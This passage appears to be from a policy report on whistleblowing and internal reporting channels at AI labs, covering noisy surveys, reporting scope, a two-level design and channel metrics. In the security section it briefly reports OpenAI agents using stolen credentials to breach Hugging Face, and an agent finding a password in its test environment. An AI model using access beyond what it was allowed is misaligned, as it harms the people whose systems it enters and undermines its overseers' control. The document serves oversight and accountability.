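Adding random errors to the answers can reduce that worry, because nobody can then be sure what any one person said. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's random investigations protect reporters in a similar way.

In the oldest version, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, respondents add the noise themselves. For example, people privately roll a die, say "yes" if it lands on 1 or 2, and otherwise answer truthfully. But someone afraid to say "yes" can ignore the die. Suppose 6% of staff have seen misconduct. If everyone follows the rules, about 37% will say "yes". If a quarter of those who roll a 1 or 2 say "no" anyway, only 29% will say "yes", less than the third that the die alone should produce. The usual calculation then gives a misconduct rate of about −6%.

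In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) used a method they call hard garbling. The survey system records every "yes" as "yes", but also changes a fixed share of "no" answers (20% in their study) to "yes".

Suppose a lab asks 500 employees whether they have seen anyone misreport a safety test, and 50 of them answer "yes". The system also changes 90 of the other 450 answers to "yes", so it records 140, or 28%. If *s* is the recorded share and *r* is the share who really answered "yes", then:

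*s* = *r* + 0.2(1 − *r*), so *r* = (*s* − 0.2) / 0.8

When *s* is 28%, this gives 0.08 / 0.8 = 10%, the correct share. The lab learns the rate without knowing which 50 people said "yes".

If the records leaked, a manager who saw a "yes" next to someone's name would know there was a 50 in 140 chance, or about 36%, that the person had really answered yes. That is well short of proof, but higher than the 10% chance for an employee picked at random. More noise would protect people better but make the results less precise.

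The noise matters more in small groups. If the system changes each answer independently, the number of changes varies by chance. In a safety team of 50 where 10% say "yes", the typical error in the estimate is almost 7 percentage points. Boudreau and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing in advance which answers would become "yes", exactly two in every ten. In the same team, that would cut the typical error to about 2 points, but it gives people somewhat less protection if the data leak.

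### A trial in Bangladesh

Boudreau and colleagues tested the method at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers from a university institute phoned 2,245 workers outside working hours and asked whether their direct supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers randomly chose which workers to ask directly and which to ask with noise. They later dropped 101 interviews because one interviewer had not followed the procedure for recording answers.

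In the basic version of the direct survey, 9.9% of workers reported threats, 1.5% physical harassment and 1.8% sexual harassment. Adding noise raised these rates by 45%, 290% and 271%, respectively. The table combines all versions of each survey. Its last column gives the share of directly questioned workers who said they had been harassed and had already reported it through one of the factory's internal channels.

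| | Asked directly | Asked with noise | Had used an internal channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 8.7% | 13.5% | 3.7% |
| Physical harassment | 1.9% | 5.7% | 1.0% |
| Sexual harassment | 2.8% | 7.7% | 1.9% |

These figures suggest that an ordinary survey can make a channel look more effective than it is. Among workers who disclosed sexual harassment when asked directly, 68% had used an internal channel. But the survey with noise suggests that many more workers had been harassed. If none of those additional victims had complained to the company, its channels had received complaints from only about a quarter of all the harassed workers. The researchers couldn't check this, because they couldn't tell which recorded "yes" answers were real and so couldn't ask those workers what they had done. However, workers who wouldn't tell a confidential interviewer had probably not told the company either.

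The researchers also tried two simpler ways of building trust. Some interviewers chatted about family and hobbies first, and some left out questions about the worker's team and supervisor. Neither had a clear effect overall. There were signs that the noise worked better with these steps, perhaps because workers have to trust the interviewer to add it as promised.

#### Did the noise cause the increase?

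Workers might have said "yes" more often because the procedure confused them. About 9% got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When the researchers counted all of those workers' answers as "no", the noise still raised each of the three rates by nearly 4 percentage points.

The script also told workers that it was "safe to report an issue", and this reassurance might have mattered more than the noise. To check, the researchers asked everyone one more sensitive question, without noise, about supervisors obstructing requests for leave. Workers who had just answered with noise were no more likely than the others to say "yes", which suggests that they understood when they had extra protection. The researchers accept that this doesn't settle the matter and propose repeating the trial with the same script but changing only one answer in 100.

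They also assume that nobody falsely claims to have been harassed. That is plausible when victims face stigma and the company sees only totals, but less plausible if answering "yes" could hurt a rival's career.

#### Isolated victims

The researchers also estimated how harassment was spread across 112 production teams, with about seven respondents in each. In 40% of teams, at least one worker reported sexual harassment. But in a team with one victim, the chance of finding a second was only 8%. For threats, it was 17%. A company that waited for a second complaint before investigating would miss most cases. The engineer may be the only person who noticed the missing tasks, so a lab that adopted this rule because it had too many reports to investigate could miss the problem.

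Staff at AI labs would probably understand the arithmetic better than most people, and a lab could let them inspect the code that adds the noise. But a lab can't open an investigation into someone based on an answer the system may have changed. If a survey suggested that 10% of staff had seen someone misreport a safety test, the lab would know it had a serious problem, but it would still need one of those staff to come forward to learn which test it was.

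## Which concerns a lab's channel should cover

A lab has to decide which reports its channel will accept, whom it promises not to punish, and which reports it will investigate. People who argue about scope often treat these as one decision, although some parts require far more of the lab than others. Reading a report takes minutes, and a promise not to punish an honest reporter requires little of the lab, but an investigation can take weeks of a scarce expert's time. So a lab can accept many more kinds of report than it can investigate, and protect the people who make them.

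### Three positions

The narrowest rule would protect only reports of breaches of the law or of the lab's safety framework. Anthropic's published channel works roughly like this, though AIWI found it unclear how it relates to the company's other internal policies. A breach-only rule helps because staff can read it in advance and an investigator can compare what happened with a text. It also addresses the fear, which Transformer attributes to executives, that whistleblowing could make their companies unmanageable.

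The main argument against the breach-only rule is that it would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. Bullock and Arnold (2025) gave this warning in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, responding to a draft that seemed to protect reports of dangers that broke no law only if the company had violated its own policies. Suppose one lab promises to run a 200-task test, another promises "appropriate testing", and both stop at task 120. Only the engineer at the first lab can point to a breach, so the lab that promised less faces fewer protected reports.

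Bullock and Arnold would instead protect anyone who reasonably believes that there is a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", whether or not any law has been broken. Sayidali and colleagues defend the same standard, noting that US law has used it for federal employees for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak up. In June 2026 Senators Grassley and Chris Coons proposed adding protections to the annual defence bill that were nearly the same as those in Grassley's AI whistleblower bill. Even the public health or safety standard may leave gaps. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer that "public health" might not clearly cover risks such as AI systems becoming very persuasive.

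The broadest position would protect anyone who raises a safety concern in good faith. The Right to Warn signatories asked for a process for "risk-related concerns" and set no minimum level of danger. OpenAI accepts concerns about gaps in its launch processes and emerging risks from new capabilities, among other things. The argument for such broad protection is that early signs of a problem are often vague, and the person who notices them may not be able to tell how serious they are. There is also a precedent in US law. Bullock and Arnold cite a federal statute that protects railway workers who report "in good faith" on "a hazardous safety or security condition".

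I think the serious-danger standard is the best of the three for a statute, and the broadest rule is best for a lab's own channel. A statute gives people a right to sue, so lawmakers have a reason to keep ordinary disagreements out of court, whereas a lab can just read a weak report and close it.

### Trade secrets, noise and settled decisions

Labs have good reasons to worry about trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

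The risk of exposing secrets is a much stronger objection to press leaks than to internal reports. It still applies to some extent inside a lab, because labs keep some secrets from most of their own staff, and a compliance officer may not be allowed to know how a model is built. The lab can avoid most of the problem by asking employees who file reports to say where the evidence is instead of attaching it. A competitor would learn almost nothing from a report such as "the biology run stopped at task 120, and the logs are in the usual place".

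Reports to outsiders need firmer limits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses how parties to an AI agreement could check each other's compliance. It suggests protecting people who share high-level descriptions of a possible violation and the information needed to investigate it. It would not protect people who transfer models, data or code, unless they use technology that keeps the material confidential. Bullock and Arnold propose a secure government hotline or office, which would also reassure companies that their secrets would be protected.

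*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that whistleblower protection is only a partial answer to the secrecy around AI. But it also cites the legal scholar Mark Lemley's suggestion that legal protection for trade secrets may encourage companies to share more, because they can rely less on physical barriers. If he is right, a lab with good legal remedies against theft can let more of its staff see and discuss safety evidence.

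Confidentiality is a poor reason to keep the reporting policy itself private. AIWI points out that such policies contain procedures and guarantees, not trade secrets. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Google DeepMind had no public policy and had not explained why.

The objection about noise is that weak reports will bury the serious ones. How much this matters depends on triage, as the example of the lab with 40 investigations a year showed. OpenAI tries to reduce the number of formal reports by encouraging staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions first, because evaluating them takes a lot of context. This is sensible for most concerns, but OpenAI is right not to require it, because an engineer who has asked about the missing tasks in a team meeting can no longer report them anonymously.

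Managers may also fear that staff will use the channel to reopen arguments they lost. OpenAI asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was well-intentioned, soundly reasoned and properly debated. If so, it tells them, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." That is fair, since a company couldn't release anything if every employee could restart every decision. But employees who didn't take part in the debate often can't tell how good it was.

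A lab could reopen a decision only when a report contains an important fact that the decision-makers didn't have, or shows that one of them had an undisclosed conflict of interest. The employee who made the report should stay protected whether or not the lab reopens the decision.

### Facts and judgments

Anyone with access to the logs can check whether a run stopped at task 120, but two experts who have read the same logs may disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to release.

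A factual report should go to an investigator who can see the evidence and doesn't work for the people involved. The investigator should conclude that the report is true, false or impossible to settle. The deadline should depend on what the lab is about to do. Thirty days may be fine for a report about a missing expense record, but the investigator has to reach a conclusion on a report about a test before the release.

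When a concern is about a judgment, the lab should have a qualified person who isn't responsible for the launch date read it. The decision-maker should then answer in writing, with reasons, and the lab should keep both the concern and the answer. If the disagreement is about severe harm, a board committee should see them too. The employee may still lose the argument, but people can later check who was right and whether the reasons made sense at the time. OpenAI's review of safety concerns covers part of this, but the company doesn't promise a reasoned answer.

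Many concerns combine facts that can be checked with a judgment. The two OpenAI employees who warned that the company was not properly monitoring its models were partly making a judgment about what proper monitoring is, but somebody could still have listed which test runs had no monitor. A good handler would ask what the employees had seen, get the facts checked within days, and send the results to the decision-makers along with the question of judgment.

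This suggests a channel with two levels. An event report describes something that happened without accusing anyone, and the reporter only has to be honest. A misconduct report alleges that someone knowingly or recklessly broke a rule or deceived others. The reporter must reasonably believe the allegation, because even a mistaken accusation can damage a career. Concerns about judgments would also go in at the event level, but would receive a written answer instead of a factual finding. Staff would use one form for everything, and the handlers would sort the reports.

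### Five kinds of concern

A lab could use the following triggers. Most of them, like the entries on the EU's list of reportable aviation events, describe something an employee can see.

| Concern | Trigger | Belief needed | First recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | A required test didn't run, stopped early or used a different version of the model, or someone withheld or altered its result | Honesty about what the person saw | A technical reviewer outside the testing and release teams |
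| Security | A person or AI agent exceeded their permitted access, or a protection the lab relies on is missing, weak or switched off | An honest suspicion | The security response team, and also an outside reviewer if that team already knows |
| Misleading statements | A statement about safety conflicts with the lab's records in a way that could change someone's decision | Honesty to report the conflict, reasonable belief to allege deceit | Compliance staff who didn't approve the statement, or an independent director if it went to the board |
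| Safety framework | The lab skipped a required step, or weakened it without following its own amendment procedure | Honesty to report the gap, reasonable belief to allege intent | The officer who runs the framework, or an independent director if that officer was involved |
| Obstruction and retaliation | Someone keeps from evaluators what they are entitled to see, or treats a person worse after a report | Honesty to report what happened, reasonable belief to allege the motive | An investigator who answers to an independent director |

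#### Safety tests

The engineer's 80 missing tasks are a clear example. She doesn't need to know why they are missing to report them, and the reviewer should be able to hold the release until someone has opened the logs.

A harder case is a team that gets an alarming score, finds a bug in the test, fixes it and reports only the score from the rerun. The team may well have done good work. But readers of the release documents can't judge that without knowing about the first run, so the channel should cover its omission.

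Concerns about short testing schedules are also hard to classify. If testers completed the plan in the week it allowed, an employee who thinks a week was too short is making a judgment. But each part of the plan that testers dropped to finish on time is an event.

#### Security and AI agents

The July breach of Hugging Face would easily meet the trigger, since the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to break in. An employee who sees an agent using credentials nobody gave it should be able to report it before she knows what it did with them. This category needs the lowest threshold because an attack may still be going on.

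If an agent finds a password in its test environment and doesn't use it, that is also worth reporting as a near miss, because the next agent might use it. By contrast, "our defences couldn't stop a foreign intelligence service" is a judgment unless the employee can name a missing protection.

OpenAI has begun to build something similar to the lower level. On 16 September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will track, investigate and disclose cases of models behaving in ways their developers didn't intend. With the framework, it released six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. A framework about model behaviour may not cover cases where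 a monitor was switched off during a run in which nothing went wrong, so the lab would need to list that kind of event separately.

#### Misleading statements

If a lab publishes a summary calling the 120-task test complete, an employee who has seen from the logs that it wasn't has clear grounds to report it. The same is true if an executive tells the board, an investor, a regulator or an outside evaluator that no security incident has occurred when one has. The employee can report the mismatch without claiming that anyone lied, since whoever wrote the summary may have worked from an old draft.

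Broken promises are harder to classify. On 12 September 2026 Altman publicly committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, according to Korbak and colleagues. In November the company announced a pilot with four organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Many safety researchers said the pilot fell far short of the promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot but agreed that it did not meet Altman's commitment. He thought it plausible that OpenAI had met its separate commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September.

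OpenAI called the pilot a first phase, so wider access may follow. An employee whose only concern is that the pilot is too limited would add little to the debate outsiders are already having. She would have something to report if she had seen a document showing that the company never intended to widen access, or if the company had falsely told a regulator that it had already widened access.

#### Noncompliance and quiet weakening

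Releasing a model without a risk assessment that the framework requires is clear noncompliance, but openly announcing a change to the framework is not, even if the change weakens it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a changelog going back to the first version in September 2023, so employees can see what changed and when. If someone thinks a published change was unwise, the lab should answer that concern as a disagreement about judgment.

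A lab can quietly weaken its framework without editing it. Suppose the framework still requires a "comprehensive" test, but an internal guide lowers the number of tasks that counts as comprehensive from 200 to 120. The lab may have good technical reasons and may even be complying with the text, but outsiders and directors would probably still assume that the test had 200 tasks. An employee should be able to report that difference without first proving that anyone broke the framework. Because these documents change often, she should also keep her protection if she relied on an old version by mistake.

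#### Obstruction and retaliation

A manager who tells staff not to mention a failed run to an evaluator is obstructing the evaluation if the run falls within its agreed scope. Redactions are harder to judge. Anthropic can't veto what the evaluator METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic and METR should settle any disagreement about whether a paragraph reveals an architecture. But an employee who knows that someone labelled a bad test result as architecture information to hide it should be able to report that.

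Evaluators can expose some obstruction themselves. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work there. But evaluators can't use these rights to expose missing information they don't know about, so employees still need a way to report the obstruction.

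Retaliation is clear when a manager removes an employee from a project and says it's because she reported a concern. A poor performance rating three months after the report is borderline. The employee can describe the timing and the change in her treatment, but only an investigator can compare her rating with those of colleagues who did similar work. The lab shouldn't expect her to prove the motive before it investigates.

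### Who should have protection

A lab should protect anyone whose work gives them access to the relevant facts, including contractors, interns and people employed by partner organisations. The no-retaliation clause in Google's code of conduct covers employees and the extended workforce, according to the Future of Life Institute. AIWI was still trying to clarify how far Anthropic's policy covers research partners and the extended workforce.

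OpenAI's policy covers its extended workforce, but a footnote tells these workers to go to their primary employer first if the concern doesn't involve OpenAI employees and isn't an emergency. That makes sense for a dispute about an agency's payroll, but it works less well when a contractor finds a flaw in a safety test and can't tell whether an OpenAI employee caused it. The agency may not understand the flaw and may not want to upset an important client. Safety concerns should therefore go straight to the lab.

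Bommasani and colleagues mention the extra cost of covering contractors, which should be small if contractors can use the existing form. The lab's promise not to retaliate has to cover the ways it can punish a contractor, such as ending the contract early or asking the agency to send someone else.

Former staff no longer have a job to lose and may be freer to describe a problem they saw a year ago, but the lab may still control their equity or threaten to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The reporting form has to work without a company login so that they can use it.

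OpenAI also protects people who refuse to participate in misconduct, take part in an investigation or help someone else raise a concern. A lab should extend this protection to people it wrongly suspects of reporting. If five people opened the relevant logs and a manager punishes the wrong one, the other four will still learn that reporting can get them punished.

### Talking to outside evaluators

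Contact with outsiders needs its own rule, because the same conversation can be part of an employee's job or grounds for firing her. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 asked the company for such a rule. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* notes that employees may worry that talking to outside reviewers will breach their confidentiality agreements. It recommends that companies explain what those agreements cover and what staff should share.

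Anthropic has made sharing the default for METR's team, whose six researchers have company laptops and office space. According to Сизов, it encourages staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. A written rule at any lab could go further:

- The lab publishes to all staff a list of approved evaluators, with the subjects and dates each agreement covers.
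- Staff may answer these evaluators' questions and volunteer relevant concerns without asking a manager.
- They may not hand over model weights, training data, code or customer data except through the secure system that the lab and the evaluator have agreed on.
- A named person answers questions about the limits within one working day.
- Anyone who makes an honest mistake and reports it promptly gets a correction, not a dismissal.

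Contact with other outside organisations would still require written permission, except for reports to the authorities.

This rule would have clarified some of the October disputes. METR would have been on the list, so Korbak could not have been faulted for talking to it, though he could still have been faulted for what he sent and how he sent it. Balesni was working on an agreement between companies, which is not an evaluation, so he would have needed a written mandate naming the people he could talk to.

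The rule would also have to specify which messaging apps staff may use. OpenAI already lists "using non-approved communication channels" as an example of misconduct. That could cover Signal, but the company has not said publicly whether it relied on this provision for the dismissals. Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to communication with METR.

Staff may also fear that their employer will notice who talks to an evaluator for a long time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests giving every employee a visit of equal length, so that whistleblowers don't stand out. This would be impractical for a whole company, but an evaluator could spend half an hour with each of the five people who opened the engineer's logs.

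### Testing the two-level design

The two-level design protects trade secrets fairly well, because an event report can be short and the evidence can stay where it is. The reviewer still needs permission to see that evidence, so a lab with very secret projects would have to clear at least one reviewer for each.

Noise is a bigger problem, since a low bar will bring in more reports. Suppose a lab receives 400 event reports a year and a first check takes an hour on average. The first checks would then take 400 hours, or ten weeks of one person's time. If one report in ten needs a full investigation, the lab has 40 investigations to do, the most that the lab in the earlier example could manage. If each first check takes four hours because the reviewer has to ask other teams for the logs, the same reports take 40 weeks. The lab should therefore give the reviewer direct access to the logs before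 it widens the scope. It should also expect the reviewer to miss some serious problems.

A low bar might also lead poor performers to file false reports, as in the Hamburg experiment, but an employee who knowingly filed one would have no protection.

Most settled decisions would stand. If the engineer's report shows that the decision-makers thought all 200 tasks had run, they have to reconsider the release. If they knew that some had not run and accepted that, they give her their reasons in writing and the release can go ahead. Some employees will find this unsatisfying, particularly those who think the company is moving too fast.

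One weakness of this design is that a manager who had knowingly misdescribed a result could call it an event and promise to improve the procedure. To prevent this, someone outside the manager's department should decide whether a report moves up to the misconduct level, and cases of deliberate falsification should always move up. American airlines' reporting programmes also exclude deliberate falsification. Unlike at OpenAI, the engineer wouldn't have to guess anyone's intentions when she files, because her report would start as an event and move up if the evidence pointed to deceit.

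No AI lab has published results from a design like this, so the case for it comes largely from experience in other industries. An American engineer who honestly reports an interrupted test that turns out not to matter may have no protection beyond the lab's promise, unless the lab's policy explicitly creates enforceable rights.

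## How a lab's channel could be measured

A lab that built the two-level channel would still have to check whether it worked. The easiest method is to count reports, but this leaves out the problems that staff didn't report. Some other measures better show whether the channel works, but a single lab has so few cases that chance can change the results a lot.

### One lab's year

Other industries have measured their channels for years. The largest set of figures comes from NAVEX, the hotline supplier whose data Welch and Stubben used. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC (2025), surveyed 134 companies, which had received 8,095 reports in the year to June 2025. Another hotline supplier, Safecall (2026), found that 56% of its cases were anonymous.

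None of them has a separate benchmark for AI labs. The table compares the two larger sets with one year at an invented lab with 4,000 staff. The lab received 60 reports and closed 54 by the end of the year.

| Indicator | Formula | Invented lab | NAVEX (median) | ASIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 staff | reports ÷ staff × 100 | 60 ÷ 4,000 × 100 = 1.5 | 1.65 | 0.22 (median) |
| Anonymous share | anonymous reports ÷ all reports | 33 ÷ 60 = 55% | 55% | over 50% (average) |
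| Substantiation rate | closed reports that proved at least partly true ÷ closed reports | 20 ÷ 54 = 37% | 44% | 24% (average) |
| Days to first reply | median days from filing to a reply from a person | 2 | – | – |
| Days to closure | median days from filing to closing | 30 | 28 | 49 (average) |
| Share leading to a change | closed reports after which the lab changed something ÷ closed reports | 8 ÷ 54 = 15% | – | – |
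| Share reaching the board | severe reports that directors saw ÷ all severe reports | 6 ÷ 8 = 75% | – | – |
| Extra departures | share of named reporters who left − share of similar colleagues who left | 19% − 10% = 9 points | – | – |
| Capture rate | incidents that staff had reported through the channel ÷ incidents that staff knew about beforehand | 2 ÷ 6 = 33% | – | – |

The lab looks fairly ordinary wherever there is a benchmark, but the benchmarks cover what is easiest to count. There are no directly comparable figures for whether reports changed anything or how many known problems went unreported.

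### Reports per 100 staff

NAVEX's median is more than seven times ASIC's, and much of the gap probably comes from how they count. NAVEX leaves out organisations that received fewer than 10 reports in the year. A lab with 4,000 staff and ASIC's median rate would receive about nine, so NAVEX would leave it out. ASIC included the 30 companies that had received none, six of which had more than 2,500 employees.

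The rate also depends on which concerns a company records. In NAVEX's data, organisations that log concerns from every source, including emails and conversations with managers, had a median of 2.36, while those that log only web forms and phone calls had a median of 1.06. The regulator ASIC gives NAVEX's median for 2024 as 2.21, but that is the figure for organisations that log every source. The median for all of NAVEX's customers was 1.57. Location matters too. NAVEX (2025) found that organisations based in North America received more than twice as many reports as those in Europe.

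A higher rate can mean that more staff know about the channel. Among Australian companies with at least 5,000 employees, the median rate was 0.45 where staff had recurring training, 0.19 where they had training only on joining, and 0.05 where they had none. These companies may differ in other ways, but the training is unlikely to have caused misconduct.

A lab should count event reports separately. If its staff also filed 400 reports of interrupted tests and near misses, it would have more than 11 reports per 100 staff, and comparing that rate with a misconduct hotline's rate would be pointless.

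### Anonymity and substantiation

A rise in the share of reports made anonymously may mean that staff trust the lab less, or only that a better web form has led more of them to report online. In the median organisation in NAVEX's data, 71% of web reports were anonymous, compared with 50% of phone reports and 3% of reports made in other ways, such as in person. If a lab replaced its phone line with a web form, the anonymous share would probably rise even if staff trusted management as much as before.

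The share of anonymous reporters who come back to read messages and answer questions is a more useful measure. NAVEX puts the median at 31%. If 10 of the lab's 33 anonymous reporters came back, its rate would be about 30%, close to the median, and investigators could not have asked the other 23 any questions.

The substantiation rate depends on whether unresolved reports are counted. The lab's investigators found 20 reports at least partly true and 25 untrue, and could not settle the other nine. Dividing 20 by all 54 closed reports gives 37%. NAVEX leaves out reports with insufficient information, which would give 20 ÷ 45, or 44%. NAVEX's median is also 44%, so the lab matches it under NAVEX's formula but is seven points below it if all closed reports are counted.

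A low substantiation rate may mean that staff file weak reports, that investigators do poor work, or that witnesses stay silent, as in Ercole's model. The rate also depends on the mix of reports. Organisations substantiated a median of 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones. Across all the reports in NAVEX's data, they substantiated 83% of those about imminent threats and 16% of those about retaliation, which is much harder to prove. The middle 80% of organisations had overall rates from 8% to 83%, so only a very unusual lab would fall outside that range.

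### Speed

The time to first reply should run until a person who has read the report answers it. Otherwise a lab could get a perfect score with an automatic email.

Typical closure times hide the slowest cases. If nine reports take 10 days each and one takes 200, the median is 10 days and the mean is 29. Neither figure includes reports that are still open. The invented lab has six open reports, which could be its most serious ones, so it should also state how long they have been open.

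Faster investigations are not always better. The four Australian companies that finished investigations in under three weeks on average substantiated only 15% of reports, while the slower groups averaged between 26% and 33%. The fast companies may have had simpler cases or may have stopped looking too soon, but four companies are too few to tell.

For an AI lab, whether investigators reach a finding before the decision it concerns matters more than the median time they take. Suppose eight of the 60 reports were about an upcoming release, and investigators reached a finding on five of them before the release date. The lab learns more from that five out of eight than from a 30-day median. If the engineer with six days until the launch waited the median 30 days, her report would be one of the three without a finding by the release date.

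Reports can also arrive too late for anyone to act on them. NAVEX found a median gap of eight days between an incident and the report about it. If the engineer had waited that long, the model would already have been out for two days.

### Changes and the board

In NAVEX's 2025 data on misconduct hotlines, organisations most often responded to substantiated reports by disciplining someone. They changed a policy after 7.1% of these reports and took no action after 13.7%. A lab that wants to learn from errors should aim to make changes more often than that. It should also count changes that follow unsubstantiated reports, such as finishing a test that a server failure had cut short.

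The lab should count only changes that somebody can point to, such as a test it ran again or a release it delayed.

The share of severe reports that reaches the board depends on who decides which reports are severe. In the example, the compliance team marked six reports as severe and sent all six to the directors, so by its own count the share was 100%. An independent reader then went through all 60 reports and found eight severe ones. By that count the share was 75%, and one of the two reports the directors didn't receive might be the one they most needed to see.

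Directors may also receive too little detail to judge the channel. In ASIC's survey, 92% of companies told senior management how many reports they received, but only 43% told them how long cases took.

### What happens to the people who report

The lab knows who filed 27 of its 60 reports, and those 27 came from different people. A year later, five of these people have left and two don't want to be interviewed. The lab interviews the other 20, checks their records and finds no retaliation.

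This is weaker evidence than it seems. If the true retaliation rate is *r*, and investigators always recognise retaliation, the chance of finding none among 20 people is:

(1 − *r*)^20

This probability stays above 5% until *r* reaches about 14%, so the result is compatible with retaliation against one reporter in seven. The interviews also missed the five who left, who are the most likely to have been badly treated.

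Personnel records cover all 27 reporters. Five of them left, or 19%, compared with 10% of colleagues with the same seniority, similar jobs and similar performance ratings before the reports. The higher rate is worrying but could be due to chance. Even if reporters were no more likely to leave than those colleagues, five or more of the 27 would leave about 13% of the time. The lab can compare pay rises and promotions in the same way.

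A real difference would not prove retaliation either, because someone who thinks the lab is unsafe may want to leave even if it treats her well. The comparison also misses milder retaliation and can't include anonymous reporters.

The comparison could expose reporters, because somebody has to link their names to their pay. If the compliance team asked human resources for the records of only the 27 reporters, human resources would learn who they were. Human resources should instead send the records of all 4,000 staff to an analyst outside both departments, who can match them with the list of reporters and then delete the list.

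### Capture rate

The capture rate is the share of problems known to staff that they reported through the channel. It comes closest to measuring how often staff stay silent about problems they know of. During the year the lab confirmed 10 safety or security incidents. After each one, investigators asked the people involved what they had known and searched old messages for warnings. Staff had known about the underlying problem in six cases and had reported two of those six through the channel, so the capture rate is one third.

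The four incidents that nobody foresaw don't count against the channel, because staff can't report what they don't know. Those incidents may show that the lab needs better monitoring.

Investigators have to decide what counts as knowing about a problem. After an incident, a vague worry can look like a clear warning, and people who said nothing may deny that they noticed. The lab also has to decide how to treat warnings that staff raised outside the formal channel. For example, the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring would not count towards the capture rate if they never used that channel. A lab could publish a second figure for problems that staff raised by any route. If that figure were high and the capture rate low, the lab would need to look at how managers respond before it advertised the hotline.

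More seriously, the capture rate can make a good channel look bad. When staff report a problem and the lab fixes it in time, no incident happens, so the success is left out of the rate. If a lab fixed every reported problem in time, only unreported problems would cause incidents, and its capture rate would be zero.

Suppose the invented lab's eight changes each fixed a problem before it caused an incident. If the lab counted those problems too, its channel would have captured 10 of 14 known problems, or 71%. That rate is too high because the lab can't count unreported problems that haven't caused an incident yet. Random audits would give a fairer sample. If auditors found a problem that staff already knew about, they could check whether anyone had reported it.

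The nearest published figure comes from a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, which sells whistleblowing software. According to AIWI's summary, a third of the companies that had lost money through misconduct uncovered more than 80% of the loss through their reporting channels. This figure measures the share of money lost rather than the share of problems, and it can't include losses the companies never discovered.

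### Why one year at one lab is not enough

The lab sent 24 test reports through its channel and got no response to three of them. That is a loss rate of 12.5%, but the 95% interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result) runs from about 3% to 32%. If real reports disappeared at the same rate, staff filed about 69 and the lab never read nine of them. Across the interval, the number of missing reports ranges from about two to 29.

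The capture rate is even less certain. With two reports out of six known problems, the confidence interval runs from 4% to 78%. If the lab captured three out of six the next year, its rate would rise from 33% to 50%, and the compliance team might mistake one additional report for evidence that the channel had improved.

Pooling the results helps. The table shows what would happen if five labs had the same results, or one lab had them for five years running.

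| Measure | One lab, one year | Five labs, or five years |
|---|---|---|
| Lost test reports | 3 of 24 (3–32%) | 15 of 120 (7–20%) |
| Retaliation found | 0 of 20 (true rate could be 14%) | 0 of 100 (true rate could be 3%) |
| Capture rate | 2 of 6 (4–78%) | 10 of 30 (17–53%) |

Pooling test results across years is of little use if the lab rebuilt its channel during that period. Pooling them across labs requires the labs to agree on definitions, and the average could hide one lab that loses half its reports. Each lab should therefore still review its own results and investigate every lost test report, whatever the average. It can find and fix the cause of a single failure without knowing the true failure rate.

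Even precise figures would need to be interpreted together. Suppose the lab's reports fall from 60 to 40 the next year. If audits find fewer problems and staff still say they would use the channel, the lab has probably become safer. If audits find just as many problems and staff knew about most of them, people have probably stopped reporting.

### What existing standards ask for

ISO 37002, an international standard from 2021, is a guide to running a whistleblowing system. It recommends that organisations decide what to monitor, run internal audits and have management review the results. It sets no minimum performance, and because it contains guidance rather than requirements, a lab can't get certified against it in the usual way.

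The anti-corruption group Transparency International also has principles for internal reporting systems, with more emphasis on openness. It asks organisations to review their systems regularly and publish information about how well those systems perform.

US Justice Department prosecutors use a list of questions to judge the compliance programme of a company under investigation. They ask whether the company checks that employees know about the hotline and feel comfortable using it, tracks how quickly it responds, and looks for patterns across reports. The department also suggests following a report from start to finish, which might have exposed the failures at Wells Fargo. A company can give good answers to these questions without publishing anything.

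AIWI's campaign asks labs for two levels of openness. The first is publishing the policy. The second is publishing evidence of how the system performs, and its examples include:

- the number of reports received and resolved, with summaries of what the company put right;
- retaliation complaints, and the share of reporters who later left;
- how satisfied reporters were, and how many appealed;
- the anonymous share over time;
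- surveys of whether staff know about, understand and trust the system;
- regular reviews, ideally by an independent outside auditor.

AIWI's list is the most useful of the four for an AI lab because it includes what happened to people who filed reports. Its examples don't include the capture rate, and most of them depend on someone having reported a problem. A lab could meet the second level and still know little about the problems staff never raised, unless its survey asked about them.

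### Who publishes results

None of the six AI companies that AIWI rates (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral) publishes results for its reporting channel. AIWI also found nothing in OpenAI's 2026 policy about performance indicators or regular reports on the channel to the board, staff or public. OpenAI may do these things without mentioning them in the policy.

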